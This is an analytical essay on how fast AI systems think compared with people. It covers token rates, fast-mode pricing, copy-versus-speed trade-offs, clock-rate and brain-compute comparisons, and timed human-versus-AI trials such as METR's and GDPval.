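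Artificial Analysis seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Its *LLM Leaderboard* used to rank models by tokens per second, but now ranks them by time per task and by the wait for the first token of the answer. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that wait is 145 seconds.

Each copy also runs slower when providers are busy, because they put more requests in a batch. *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* by Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second, 20% more than the 45 in another Artificial Analysis reading at the same setting. Speeds often fall after a launch as customers arrive. One public tracker measured a version of GPT-4 at about 3,000 tokens per minute shortly after its release in November 2023 and at about 1,200 some time later.

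How a user accesses the model can affect speed as much as the load does. WorkOS, a software company, ran the same coding job through OpenAI's Codex service and through OpenAI's API. The runs took 2,230 seconds through Codex and 1,544 through the API, although there were only four runs on each side. Averaged over whole runs, the output was 28 tokens per second through Codex and 39 through the API. Averages like these are useful for estimating when a job will finish, but they understate serial speed because they include time the agent spends waiting for a test suite or a web page.

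### Speeds in late 2026

The most capable models write at around 50 tokens per second. GPT-6 Astra writes at 45 to 54. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 62.2 for the larger Claude Fable 5.1. DeepSeek V4 Pro is somewhat faster, at 78.1.

Smaller and more specialised models are much faster. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis data from June, lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222 tokens per second and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at 358. Mercury 2, a diffusion model from Inception, is the fastest on that list at 1,075. Later in the year, Mercury 2.5 and Celeris-1 were the two fastest models in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*.

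*GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast Preview* (Vaughan, 2026) describes OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, a large model and the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, running on Cerebras chips at 14 times its standard speed. If the standard speed is about 50 tokens per second, the faster version generates about 700 tokens per second.

The table divides these speeds by the defensible range of human rates, 3.6 to 13.3 tokens per second.

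| Model | Tokens per second | Speed multiple |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8.2 | 0.6 to 2.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest setting | 45 | 3 to 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 4 to 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2 | 5 to 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1 | 6 to 22 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | 17 to 62 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 358 | 27 to 99 |
| Mercury 2 | 1,075 | 81 to 299 |
| Llama 70B on Cerebras | 1,500 | 113 to 417 |

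Steinhardt's median forecast in 2023 was that models in 2030 would write at 5 times human speed, or about 42 tokens per second by his estimate of human speed. The leading models of 2026 are already faster than that. Some models in the table run at 100 times human speed, but they are less capable. For a forecast of highly capable systems running at 100 times human speed to come true, one model would have to combine that speed with high capability, and no model in the table does.

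### The price of faster service

Several companies now sell the same model at two speeds, which gives outsiders some evidence of what speed costs. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the company's fast service runs the same model in a different configuration and writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second, with no change in ability. OpenAI also offers up to 2.5 times the speed on GPT-5.6 Sol and commits to more than 80 tokens per second, according to its *Fast mode for API Customers*.

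The premium has fallen quickly. When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Willison (2026) noted that it cost 6 times the normal price, or $150 per million output tokens instead of $25. By late 2026, fast mode on Claude Fable 5.2 cost $80 per million output tokens, twice the standard price of $40 listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Service | Speed gain | Price per token | Cost of one copy per hour of writing |
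|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.5 times | 6 times | 15 times |
| GPT-5.6 in Codex, mid-2026 | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 3.75 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol for developers, August to September 2026 | up to 2.5 times | 2 times | 5 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026 | up to 2.5 times | 2 times | 5 times |

The price premium for GPT-5.6 Sol is based on OpenAI's fast rate of $40 and the standard rate of $20 that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. In mid-August, Vaughan gave the standard rate as $30, which would make the premium on output only a third.

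Fast mode costs more per token, which matters to anyone who wants to run many fast copies. A copy that writes 50 tokens per second at $40 per million tokens costs $7.20 per hour. In fast mode it writes 125 tokens per second at $80 per million, or $36 per hour. That is 2.5 times the output for 5 times the money, so a job of fixed length costs twice as much and takes 40% of the time.

It may take longer than that, since Anthropic says the gain is mainly in writing speed and the wait for the first token is unchanged. A request that waits 10 seconds and then writes 1,000 tokens takes 30 seconds at 50 tokens per second and 18 seconds at 125, which is 1.7 times faster overall. The gain in Codex may be smaller still. WorkOS found that its own runs were 1.44 times faster through the API, and argues that fast mode in Codex mostly restores speed that the API already offers at the normal price.

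Prices are only a loose guide to costs. A company short of chips might charge more for speed to discourage its use, and one trying to attract programmers might charge less. The drop from 6 times to 2 times in under a year, for the same advertised speedup, probably reflects both kinds of pricing decision as well as better engineering.

Customers who can wait also pay less. *Codex CLI Service Tiers Explained* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a slow tier at about half the standard price, with delays that vary from seconds to minutes. A company that ran its whole fleet overnight on this tier could buy about twice as many tokens for the same money, which is another reason not to estimate the number of workers from the speed of a chat window.

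### Exchanging copies for speed

By Steinhardt's rule, an operator can replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that runs at k² times the speed. With k = 5, the chips that served 125 copies would serve one copy at 25 times the speed, and total throughput would fall to a fifth.

*How fast can we perform a forward pass* derives the rule by having the operator cut each matrix into pieces k times narrower in both directions and make the batch k times smaller. Each loaded model then occupies k² times as many chips and serves k times fewer requests, so each chip has k³ times less arithmetic to do per pass. But each chip runs at 1/k of its capacity, because it reads more bytes for each operation. The pass therefore finishes k² times sooner.

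By this rule, a 2.5-fold speed-up should cut throughput by a factor of about 1.6. The late 2026 premiums look roughly consistent with that, since they double the price, but the sixfold premium of February doesn't. The rule fails at high speeds because the delay in passing messages between chips doesn't shrink as the pieces get smaller. It also assumes that all the work batches well, but processing the stored context doesn't.

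The rule is easy to misapply. Steinhardt himself describes swapping a fleet of copies running at 5 times human speed for a fifth as many running at 125 times human speed. The total amount of computing is right, but the faster fleet would need 25 times as many chips while it ran. The original chips could run only 1/125 as many copies at that speed.

### The 1,000-chip forecast

Dean's forecast of 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350, is based on memory and bandwidth instead. He imagines a 2027 chip that holds 17.8 terabytes and reads 720 terabytes per second. The model has 10 trillion weights at half a byte each, so it takes up 5 terabytes. Dean reserves another 1.8 for other purposes, which leaves 11 for stored context. He expects that to hold 440 conversations of 20,000 tokens each. For each token, the chip makes one pass through the weights and context, reading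 16 terabytes in total, so it can make 45 passes per second.

For the fast option, Dean spreads each loaded model over 10 chips and gives it only 10 requests. Each pass now reads 5.3 terabytes, and the ten chips together read 7,200 terabytes per second, so each copy gets about 1,350 tokens per second. The 1,000 chips hold 100 such groups, or 1,000 copies. The slow set-up reads 36 gigabytes for every token it produces, because 440 copies share each reading of the weights. In the fast set-up only 10 copies share it, so each token requires reading 530 gigabytes. Each copy runs 30 times faster, but total throughput is about 15 times lower, entirely because of this extra reading per token.

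Most of that loss comes at the extreme. Dean's own forecast for early 2027 is 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips. His formula gives exactly this if each loaded model occupies 4 chips and serves 300 requests. For 1,000 chips, the options are:

| Chips per loaded model | Batch size | Copies | Tokens per second each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
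| 4 | 300 | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The middle option makes each copy 5 times faster and loses only 13% of the throughput. In practice, providers charge more for fast modes than this small loss would suggest, partly because Dean's calculation leaves out two costs.

The slow fleet would probably produce well under 19.8 million tokens per second. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight, so producing tokens at that rate with a 10-trillion-weight model requires about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Dean rates 1,000 of his chips as equal to 100,000 H100s, or 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Even if the chips ran four times faster at 4-bit precision, all of them would have to work at full capacity all the time. A model that uses only some of its weights for each token might need fewer operations. If the slow fleet does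 produce less than 19.8 million tokens per second, running fast reduces total output by less than a factor of 15.

Communication delays also limit speed. At 1,350 tokens per second, the fast option takes 740 microseconds per pass. Dean's model has 250 layers with two multiplications each, so a pass requires 500 multiplications in a row. *How fast can we perform a forward pass* gives a typical delay of 1.5 microseconds per multiplication, or 750 microseconds in total. Adding that to each pass would cut the fast option to about half its stated speed, though Dean says he assumes connections good enough to avoid any such bottleneck.

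The forecast's figure of 440 stored conversations per chip is also optimistic. A model with Dean's dimensions would normally need about 250 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens of context, which leaves room for 44 conversations. The forecast therefore depends on compressing the stored context about tenfold, which is plausible for current designs.

The forecast's summary gives higher figures than its details support. Dean's summary predicts about 1 million copies thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second, by the end of 2027. His table for the last quarter of 2027 has 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens per second, which is about 320 words per second, or 32 times the speed of a person who thinks at 10 words per second. Multiplying copies by speed gives the equivalent of 50 million people thinking at normal speed for the summary and about 19 million for the table. The table gives averages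 over the quarter and the summary refers to its end, which might explain part of the difference.

### Whether operators will buy speed

An operator with spare capacity can also use it for a larger model or more reasoning, and forecasters disagree about which choice will dominate. Some expect quality to matter more than speed, noting that people often preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 even though it was slower. They think people will give the most important decisions to the systems that make them best, and that these systems will run within 10 to 100 times human speed, or possibly below it. Others reply that users will pay for speed in many applications, and that an economy that doubles every few weeks couldn't run on systems that think at anything like a human pace.

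Part of the disagreement is about what speed means. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than any language model, and a weak model can produce nonsense very quickly. If a slower model solves a problem on its first attempt and a faster one never solves it, it makes little sense to say that the faster one thinks faster.

Epoch AI found that among the best available models, halving the error rate typically makes a model 2 to 6 times slower. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the wait depends mostly on how much trouble an error causes. Suppose one model takes 5 minutes and fails 20% of the time, while another takes 10 minutes and fails 10% of the time. If an automatic test catches failures immediately and the model tries again until it succeeds, the faster model needs 6.3 minutes on average and the slower one 11.1. If a person instead needs an hour to find and repair each failure, the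 average total is 17 minutes with the faster model and 16 with the slower one.

Alderson describes this from a programmer's perspective in *Speed vs intelligence*. When only a few large, slow models were good enough for his work, using a faster one saved him no time because he had to redo what it broke. Once the faster Claude Opus was also good enough, he switched to it from Claude Fable. If he is typical, demand for speed rises after a level of ability becomes common, and the newest models will usually be the slow ones.

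So far, operators seem to have used most of their speed gains to improve quality. The leading models write 5 to 8 times faster than GPT-4 did in early 2023, but at its highest setting GPT-6 Astra writes 52,000 tokens for a typical benchmark task, which far outweighs the extra speed. The last doubling of those tokens raised its score on Artificial Analysis' index from 55 to 57. Customers who choose that setting wait an extra ten minutes for the two-point improvement.

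Speed is easier to justify when a rival can act first. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where the faster trader may win most of the trades, and argues that a fast, crude system can beat a slow, clever one in such contests. But he doubts that anyone would need a complicated program written within milliseconds.

The sellers of fast modes don't expect much demand from unattended work. Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks, and Vaughan rates the Cerebras version as low in value for such tasks because no developer is waiting. That advice suits a backlog of separate jobs better than a laboratory's series of experiments in which each depends on earlier ones. Dean guesses that a leading company would value copies and speed about equally through 2027, then slightly favor speed as additional copies add less.

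## Comparing brains and chips directly

The estimates above compare words or tokens, so they depend on a human rate that nobody can measure well. Some writers compare the hardware instead, looking at how often the parts of a brain and a chip switch, how many steps each can take in a row, or how many operations each performs in total. The same AI system can look millions of times faster than a person or much slower, depending on the measure.

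### The clock-rate argument

A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse. A chip has a clock, a regular signal that sets how often its circuits can change state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the two rates in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a processor's clock ticks about 2 billion times per second. He therefore describes neurons as "a full seven orders of magnitude slower than a modern microprocessor", or ten million times slower. Signals also travel through the brain at 120 metres per second or less, while processors can exchange signals at the speed of light.

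Bostrom concludes that the brain has to do many things at once because it can't run through a long sequence of steps quickly. Others treat the ratio more like a difference in thinking speed. In TIME in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, asked readers to picture a hostile AI as "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds".

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a much lower figure in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, can flip billions of times per second, while even fast neurons fire about a hundred times. If it takes 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one neural pulse, an AI would think 10,000 times faster than a person (a billion divided by 100, then by 1,000).

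According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the book's website, the 1,000 counts only operations that have to happen one after another, and hundreds of transistors could be working on the same neuron at once. The 1,000 leaves out the work of deciding whether the neuron should fire, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would need many more than 1,000 steps in sequence. They present the 10,000 as an illustration of what physics allows, not as the speed of any existing system.

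Read that way, the claim is fairly modest, and the complexity of a neuron alone doesn't refute it. A complicated neuron might need many transistors without needing a long sequence of steps. But a forecaster can't use this argument to estimate the speed of a machine that someone will actually build, because that speed depends on how the machine uses its clock cycles.

### Why one token takes 28 million clock cycles

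Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, argues that a chip can do almost nothing useful in one clock cycle. His example is Nvidia's A100, which runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest fast memory takes about 30 cycles, and fetching it from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Starting each piece of work adds more delay, so even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic step in which a model combines its inputs with its weights, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles.

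A multiplication that keeps most of the chip's arithmetic units busy has to be much larger, and Erdil estimates that it takes at least 100 microseconds. He then counts how many a language model needs in sequence:

100 layers × 2 multiplications per layer = 200 multiplications

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per forward pass

1 second ÷ 20 milliseconds = 50 tokens per second

Counting two sequential steps per layer assumes that the two main parts of each layer run in parallel. If they run one after the other, the number of sequential steps roughly doubles and the speed roughly halves.

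A chip running at 1.41 billion cycles per second completes 28 million cycles in the 20 milliseconds the model takes to produce one token. A neuron firing at Bostrom's peak rate would fire four times in that period. Producing a single token therefore uses up the chip's ten-millionfold advantage in clock rate.

Chess is an older example of the same problem. In 1997, processors in ordinary computers were already far faster than neurons. But as Erdil points out, chess programs on those computers needed orders of magnitude more time to match the best players. They needed so many more steps to find a good move that the faster steps didn't make up for it.

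Erdil concluded in January 2024 that there was "no meaningful sense in which machine learning models today think faster than humans do". This was too strong, since a model generating 50 tokens per second is several times faster than a person by the word-based measures. He was more careful in the discussion under his post, where he agreed that AI systems can think faster than people but said that the models of the time didn't after accounting for quality, and that they were certainly not ten million times faster.

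### Could other hardware recover the lost speed?

An engineer who works on AI chips replied that the comparison was unfair, because the brain has separate physical hardware for every connection and the A100 doesn't. He calculated that Nvidia's H100 has about 564,000 units that can each multiply two numbers and add the result to a total in one cycle. In a model with 175 billion weights, about 310,000 weights would have to share each unit. He estimated that a machine with one unit per weight could run 1 to 2 million times faster than the brain.

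Applying his figures to the brain shows more clearly how much sharing slows a chip down. With 86 billion neurons and about 1,000 connections each, the brain has roughly 86 trillion connections. An H100 switches much faster than a neuron, but each of its units would have to do the work of about 150 million connections. Working through all of them once would take about 150 million cycles, so the chip could do so only 11 or 12 times per second, even if it never waited for data. It also couldn't hold that many weights in memory.

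Erdil answered that the speed of light would limit a machine big enough to avoid sharing. He imagined a chip with 10¹⁵ units, which would cover about 2 square kilometres. A signal could cross a kilometre only about 300,000 times per second, so the whole chip's clock could run no faster than that. That would be 300 times as fast as the 1,000 steps per second that the engineer assumed for the brain, rather than a million times.

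The engineer replied that nobody would build it as a single chip. He would use about 10,000 smaller chips joined by optical links, with a cluster for each layer, so no signal would have to cross the whole machine in one cycle. This seems right, and it considerably weakens Erdil's limit. But each layer still has to wait for the one before it. The engineer allowed 10 cycles per layer, which at the H100's clock rate gives about 175,000 times the brain's speed. Reaching a million times the brain's speed would require a clock rate of 10 billion cycles per second.

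The larger problem is that a machine with as much silicon as 310,000 H100s, at $40,000 each, would cost more than $12 billion and run only a single model. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build one, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon. He also thought extra speed would be of little use to the models of early 2024, which tended to go wrong within minutes.

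Another commenter defended the clock-rate comparison by comparing power densities. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If it is a millimetre thick, that is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, compared with about 0.01 for the brain. Chips are already close to the highest power density physics allows and the brain is far below it, so he argued that the brain's computations could run far faster in silicon if anyone managed to run them there.

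The ratio of 100,000 in that calculation describes available power more than speed. A brain-sized block running at a processor's power density would use a megawatt and need enough cooling to remove that much heat. The argument shows that thinking could be much faster than it is in biological brains, which Erdil doesn't deny, but not how many sequential steps a thought would take in silicon. He argues that this number rises as models become more general.

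Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the weaker claim that he expected AI systems to eventually think and act at least 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He agreed that dividing a chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate is the wrong calculation, though not entirely irrelevant. He pictured an AI founding a company. It would look up tax law, draft a job advertisement, choose an office and redesign the product, each 10 to 100 times faster than a good human founder, except when it had to wait for other people. He thought this might be decades away.

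Byrnes also said he didn't recall anyone claiming that current systems think many orders of magnitude faster than people. Erdil pointed to Yudkowsky's 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky gave the gap between processor and neuron speeds as a major reason to expect computers to overtake brains. Erdil found the claim of 10 to 100 times too vague to call true. He would probably accept that for any task, some AI system using enough computing power will one day be 10 to 100 times faster. But he thought the gain would come from better software and greater total throughput, not from a shorter wait for each token.

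### What has happened to the 50-token ceiling

Erdil used his calculation to explain why nobody was serving models much faster than 50 tokens per second. The most capable models of late 2026 still generate text at about that speed. But Cerebras has run Llama 70B at 1,500 tokens per second, 30 times his ceiling, and the fast preview of GPT-5.6 Sol probably runs at around 700.

His own figures allow for this. At 4.5 microseconds per multiplication instead of 100, the 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 tokens per second. Each multiplication has to take 100 microseconds only if the operator wants to keep an A100 busy. His ceiling was therefore closer to an economic limit than a hardware limit. His calculation also left out faster memory and speculative decoding.

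These results still don't support the clock-rate argument. On a chip that runs at a billion cycles per second, a model writing 1,500 tokens per second uses about 670,000 cycles per token. The ceiling was too low by a factor of 30, but the clock-rate argument's error for existing machines is much larger, a factor of hundreds of thousands or more.

### Counting steps in a row

A better hardware comparison counts how many steps each system can take in sequence. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used such a count to limit theories of how the brain works. A person can recognise a picture and respond in about half a second. If each neuron needs about 5 milliseconds to receive signals and pass on a result, the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row. It has to recognise the picture within those steps, although billions of neurons can be active at each one.

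Bostrom's estimate is even lower. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, he says that anything the brain does in under a second can't use much more than a hundred sequential operations, and may use only a few dozen.

One matrix multiplication is probably a language model's closest match to a neural step. A neuron combines signals from about 1,000 connections and then fires or doesn't. In a multiplication, each artificial neuron in a layer combines thousands of weighted inputs, and a simple function then sets its output. With Erdil's figure of 200 multiplications per pass, a model that writes 50 tokens per second performs 10,000 multiplications in sequence every second, compared with 200 steps per second for a brain at Feldman and Ballard's rate.

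Dividing the model's 10,000 steps per second by the brain's 200 makes the model 50 times faster. Both counts are rough, and the ratio is not a published estimate. If the brain takes 1,000 steps per second, as the engineer in Erdil's discussion assumed, the ratio is 10. At 100 steps per second, which is closer to Bostrom's limit, it is 100. A model of the same depth writing 700 tokens per second would be 700 times faster than a brain taking 200 steps per second.

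All of these ratios assume that a model's steps pass information to each other as well as a brain's do, which isn't quite true. Within one forward pass, each layer passes thousands of numbers to the next, but the last layer's result reaches the start of the next pass only as a single token. A later pass can also read the stored context, but that information can only move up through the remaining layers. Any chain of reasoning longer than 200 steps therefore has to go through written tokens, while a person can keep a half-formed idea in mind without putting it into words.

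### What a model can do in a single pass

One way to test what the steps within a pass can do is to stop the model from writing any reasoning. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave models easy math problems and required an immediate answer. He then estimated how long people take to solve problems that each model gets right half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 this was about 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every nine months.

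If Feldman and Ballard's rate holds for the whole 3.5 minutes, a person takes about 42,000 neural steps. The model has only a few hundred multiplications to find an answer. Some of the person's steps surely go into rereading the problem, writing down figures and checking them, but the gap is still large. At least for this kind of problem, a step in the model seems to achieve more than a step in the brain, so a ratio of 50 may be too low.

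The difference in elapsed time is larger still. Even if the model took a second to read a problem and return a short answer, it would be 210 times faster than a person who needs 3.5 minutes. This applies only to problems the model can solve without writing out its reasoning, and it gets half of the 3.5-minute problems wrong.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 3.5 minutes. Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long a typical entrant in a selective American mathematics competition would take, rather than timing people. Short mathematics problems also often resemble ones in a model's training data, so the model might recognise a method that a person has to work out. This is less likely with research problems.

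Greenblatt also found that recent models did better when the prompt repeated the problem several times. Repetition gives the model more places to work on the problem at once, but it adds no layers, so it can't lengthen the longest chain of steps. A count of sequential steps therefore doesn't measure this kind of gain.

Gwern thinks training could compress written reasoning into a few forward passes. If so, models could finish hard tasks much sooner without any change in their tokens per second or sequential steps per second.

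### Estimating the brain's total operations

The last method counts all the arithmetic, regardless of sequence. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication, and chip makers list how many a chip can do per second. Brains don't do arithmetic in this form, so researchers estimate how much a computer would need to do to match them.

The standard estimate comes from a 2020 report that Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He used four methods:

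- Count the brain's connections and estimate the operations needed to imitate the signals passing through them. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second through each, and 1 to 100 operations per signal, the result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.
- Find a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina, and scale up from the operations they use.
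- Work out an upper limit from energy. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, that is also the limit on operations.
- Compare how much information moves around inside a brain and inside a computer. Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly.

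He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. He warned that none of the methods directly gives the minimum needed, because the most efficient way to perform a task may not resemble the brain's. The methods can only suggest that a given amount is enough with the right software, which may be very hard to create.

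Erdil uses the same central figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain, which roughly equals one H100, though the brain uses 20 watts instead of 700. He estimates that a forward pass of a leading model in early 2024 took 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations, so the brain's capacity would be enough to run the model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He prefers this kind of comparison to one based on delays. All 8 billion people together would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second. If the world's AI systems performed orders of magnitude more than that, he thinks there would be a good case for calling AI thought faster in some important sense.

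A commenter objected that the figures for chips and brains measure different things. A chip's rating is the number of results it can deliver, while the brain's figure is an estimate of its internal activity. Even if simulating every neuron takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, a different program might produce the same thoughts with far fewer. Erdil replied that the same is true of GPT-4. Someone may later build an equally capable model that needs a tenth of the operations, but it still makes sense to ask how many GPT-4 uses now.

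His reply works for describing a brain, but not for estimating how many workers a fleet of chips could replace. Dividing the fleet's operations per second by 10¹⁵ assumes that AI software gets as much useful work out of each operation as the brain does, and that the chips always run at their rated speed and have enough memory. For 100,000 H100s, the result is 100,000 brains, but it rises to 10 million if the divisor is 10¹³ and falls to 1,000 if it is 10¹⁷.

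The mismatch with tokens is large too. If a person thinks at 10 tokens per second, then by Erdil's figures, hardware equal to one brain can write as many tokens per second as 100 to 1,000 people think. Much of the difference could come from the brain's other work, such as seeing and moving, but a token from a 2024 model may also have contained much less thought than a person's.

### One machine, three answers

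The table applies all three methods to one copy of a model with 200 sequential multiplications per pass. The copy generates 50 tokens per second on H100s and uses 10¹² operations per token, the top of Erdil's range.

| Method | AI copy, per second | Human brain, per second | AI ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | 1.755 billion clock cycles | 200 firings | 8.8 million |
| Steps in sequence | 10,000 multiplications | 200 neural steps | 50 |
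| Total operations | 5 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 0.05 |

The bottom ratio falls from 5 to 0.0005 as the estimate for the brain rises from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations. Based on the earlier word-based range, the same copy is 4 to 14 times as fast as a person.

The switching ratio is about 175,000 times the sequential one because the chip takes about 175,000 clock cycles for each multiplication in the sequence. During those cycles it fetches weights, uses the same arithmetic units for many weights in turn, and often serves other users' requests. Better hardware could remove some of this delay, so the top row indicates how much faster machines might become rather than how fast the current one thinks.

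The sequential ratio is in turn 1,000 times the ratio for total operations, because the brain does 1,000 times as many operations at each step. Dividing 10¹⁵ operations by 200 steps gives 5 × 10¹² operations per step for the brain, compared with 5 × 10⁹ for the model. The model takes steps 50 times as often, so it does a twentieth as many operations in total. Running 20 copies of the model would match the brain's total operations without making any copy think faster.

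## Timing people and AI systems on the same task

In a timed trial, a person and an AI system do the same task to the same standard, and the speed multiple is the person's elapsed time divided by the AI's. This avoids having to convert between words, operations and thoughts. The result still depends heavily on the standard the researcher sets and when the clock stops.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes the comparison with two curves, one for the person and one for the AI. Each shows the score reached for a given amount of time, tokens or money. If the curves use time, the speed multiple at a given score is:

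speed multiple = person's time to reach the score ÷ AI's time to reach the score

Suppose the task is to make a slow program run faster, and the score is the percentage of running time removed. A person removes 50% in an hour, 60% in two hours and 80% in eight. An AI agent, meaning a system that uses tools and works through many steps by itself, removes 50% in 10 minutes and 60% in an hour, but never gets past 65%. The agent is 6 times faster than the person at reaching 50% and 2 times faster at reaching 60%. It has no speed multiple at 80% because it never reaches that score.

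METR thinks that, as a rough pattern, agents do better than people on most current tasks when budgets are small and worse when budgets are large. If performance is plotted against time, the speed multiple is the same at every standard only if one curve is a copy of the other stretched along the time axis. A claim that an agent is 6 times faster therefore means little without the standard that both had to reach.

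### Rules for a fair trial

An AI system's measured speed relative to humans depends on which people are timed as well as which model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it times people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. But they lack the background knowledge of someone who works with the code every day, so METR thinks its human times are probably longer than an expert would need in their own job. If a contractor needs two hours, an employee who knows the code needs 30 minutes and an agent needs 20, the agent is 6 times as fast as the contractor but only 1.5 times as fast as the employee.

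Researchers often time only the successful attempts, which probably favours the AI. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) found that reasoning models write more tokens when they get a problem wrong than when they get the same problem right, while people spend less time on the attempts they get wrong. Leaving out failures therefore removes the models' slowest runs and people's quickest ones, both of which raise the speed multiple. *OckBench* (2025) also found that models often write many tokens on problems they rarely solve. People may show a different pattern on long jobs, where someone can struggle for days before giving up.

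A fairer rule counts every attempt until one succeeds. If the attempts are independent and someone checks each one, the average is:

time to an accepted result = (time per attempt + checking time) ÷ chance of success

If a run takes 10 minutes, checking it takes 20, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, getting a successful result takes an hour on average. But attempts at the same task often aren't independent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. Although its average success rate is about half, retrying wouldn't help on the third it always fails.

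The rules also have to specify how many copies can work at once. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), a model skipped its usual long reasoning and wrote several short proof attempts in parallel, while an automatic checker looked for a valid one. On two sets of formal mathematics problems, this cut the waiting time by factors of 6.5 and 7.2, and the model solved slightly more problems, although no single copy wrote any faster. The shorter time is the right measure of how soon an operator can have a proof, but it compares several copies with one person.

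Total agent hours also differ from waiting time, because agents can run in parallel. OpenAI reports that its internal Codex users at the 99th percentile of usage regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, which means an average of at least 2.5 agents at once.

The model's reasoning setting needs to stay fixed too. On a set of decision tasks in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and around 100 times as much at medium. At low effort it used about 200 to 500 reasoning tokens per decision, which would take 4 to 10 seconds at 50 tokens per second. METR also recommends telling both the people and the AI systems their budget and how they will be scored, since anyone with a week will plan differently from someone with a day.

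### From a first draft to an accepted result

The clearest evidence that the time spent checking AI output matters comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). *GDPval* tested models on office work from 44 occupations, including spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. For 220 of the tasks, professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and human experts and chose the better piece.

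The human experts needed 404 minutes per task on average, by their own estimates, which other professionals checked. GPT-5 generated its work 90 times faster, or in about 4.5 minutes. But a professional took 109 minutes on average to assess the result, and GPT-5's version beat the human's only 39% of the time. If a person redoes the task whenever the model's version loses, the average time is:

4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) = 360 minutes

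The person with GPT-5 finishes 12% more work per hour (404 / 360 = 1.12), even though GPT-5 generates its part 90 times faster than a person. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the speed multiple if the person kept asking the model for new attempts until one was good enough. The table gives the speed multiples for OpenAI's models under each rule.

| Model | Tasks won | Raw generation | One attempt, then a person redoes failures | Repeated attempts |
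|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Ranking the models by accepted work exactly reverses their ranking by generation speed. GPT-4o generates work fastest, but its work is accepted so rarely that using it slows people down. Repeated attempts slow them further, because each one takes another 109 minutes to review.

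Faster chips would barely change these results. If GPT-5 took no time, its multiple under the one-attempt rule would rise only from 1.12 to 1.14. A model that took as long as GPT-5 but won 80% of the time would reach 2.1, and one that always won would reach 3.6. The multiple could go much higher only if the review took less time.

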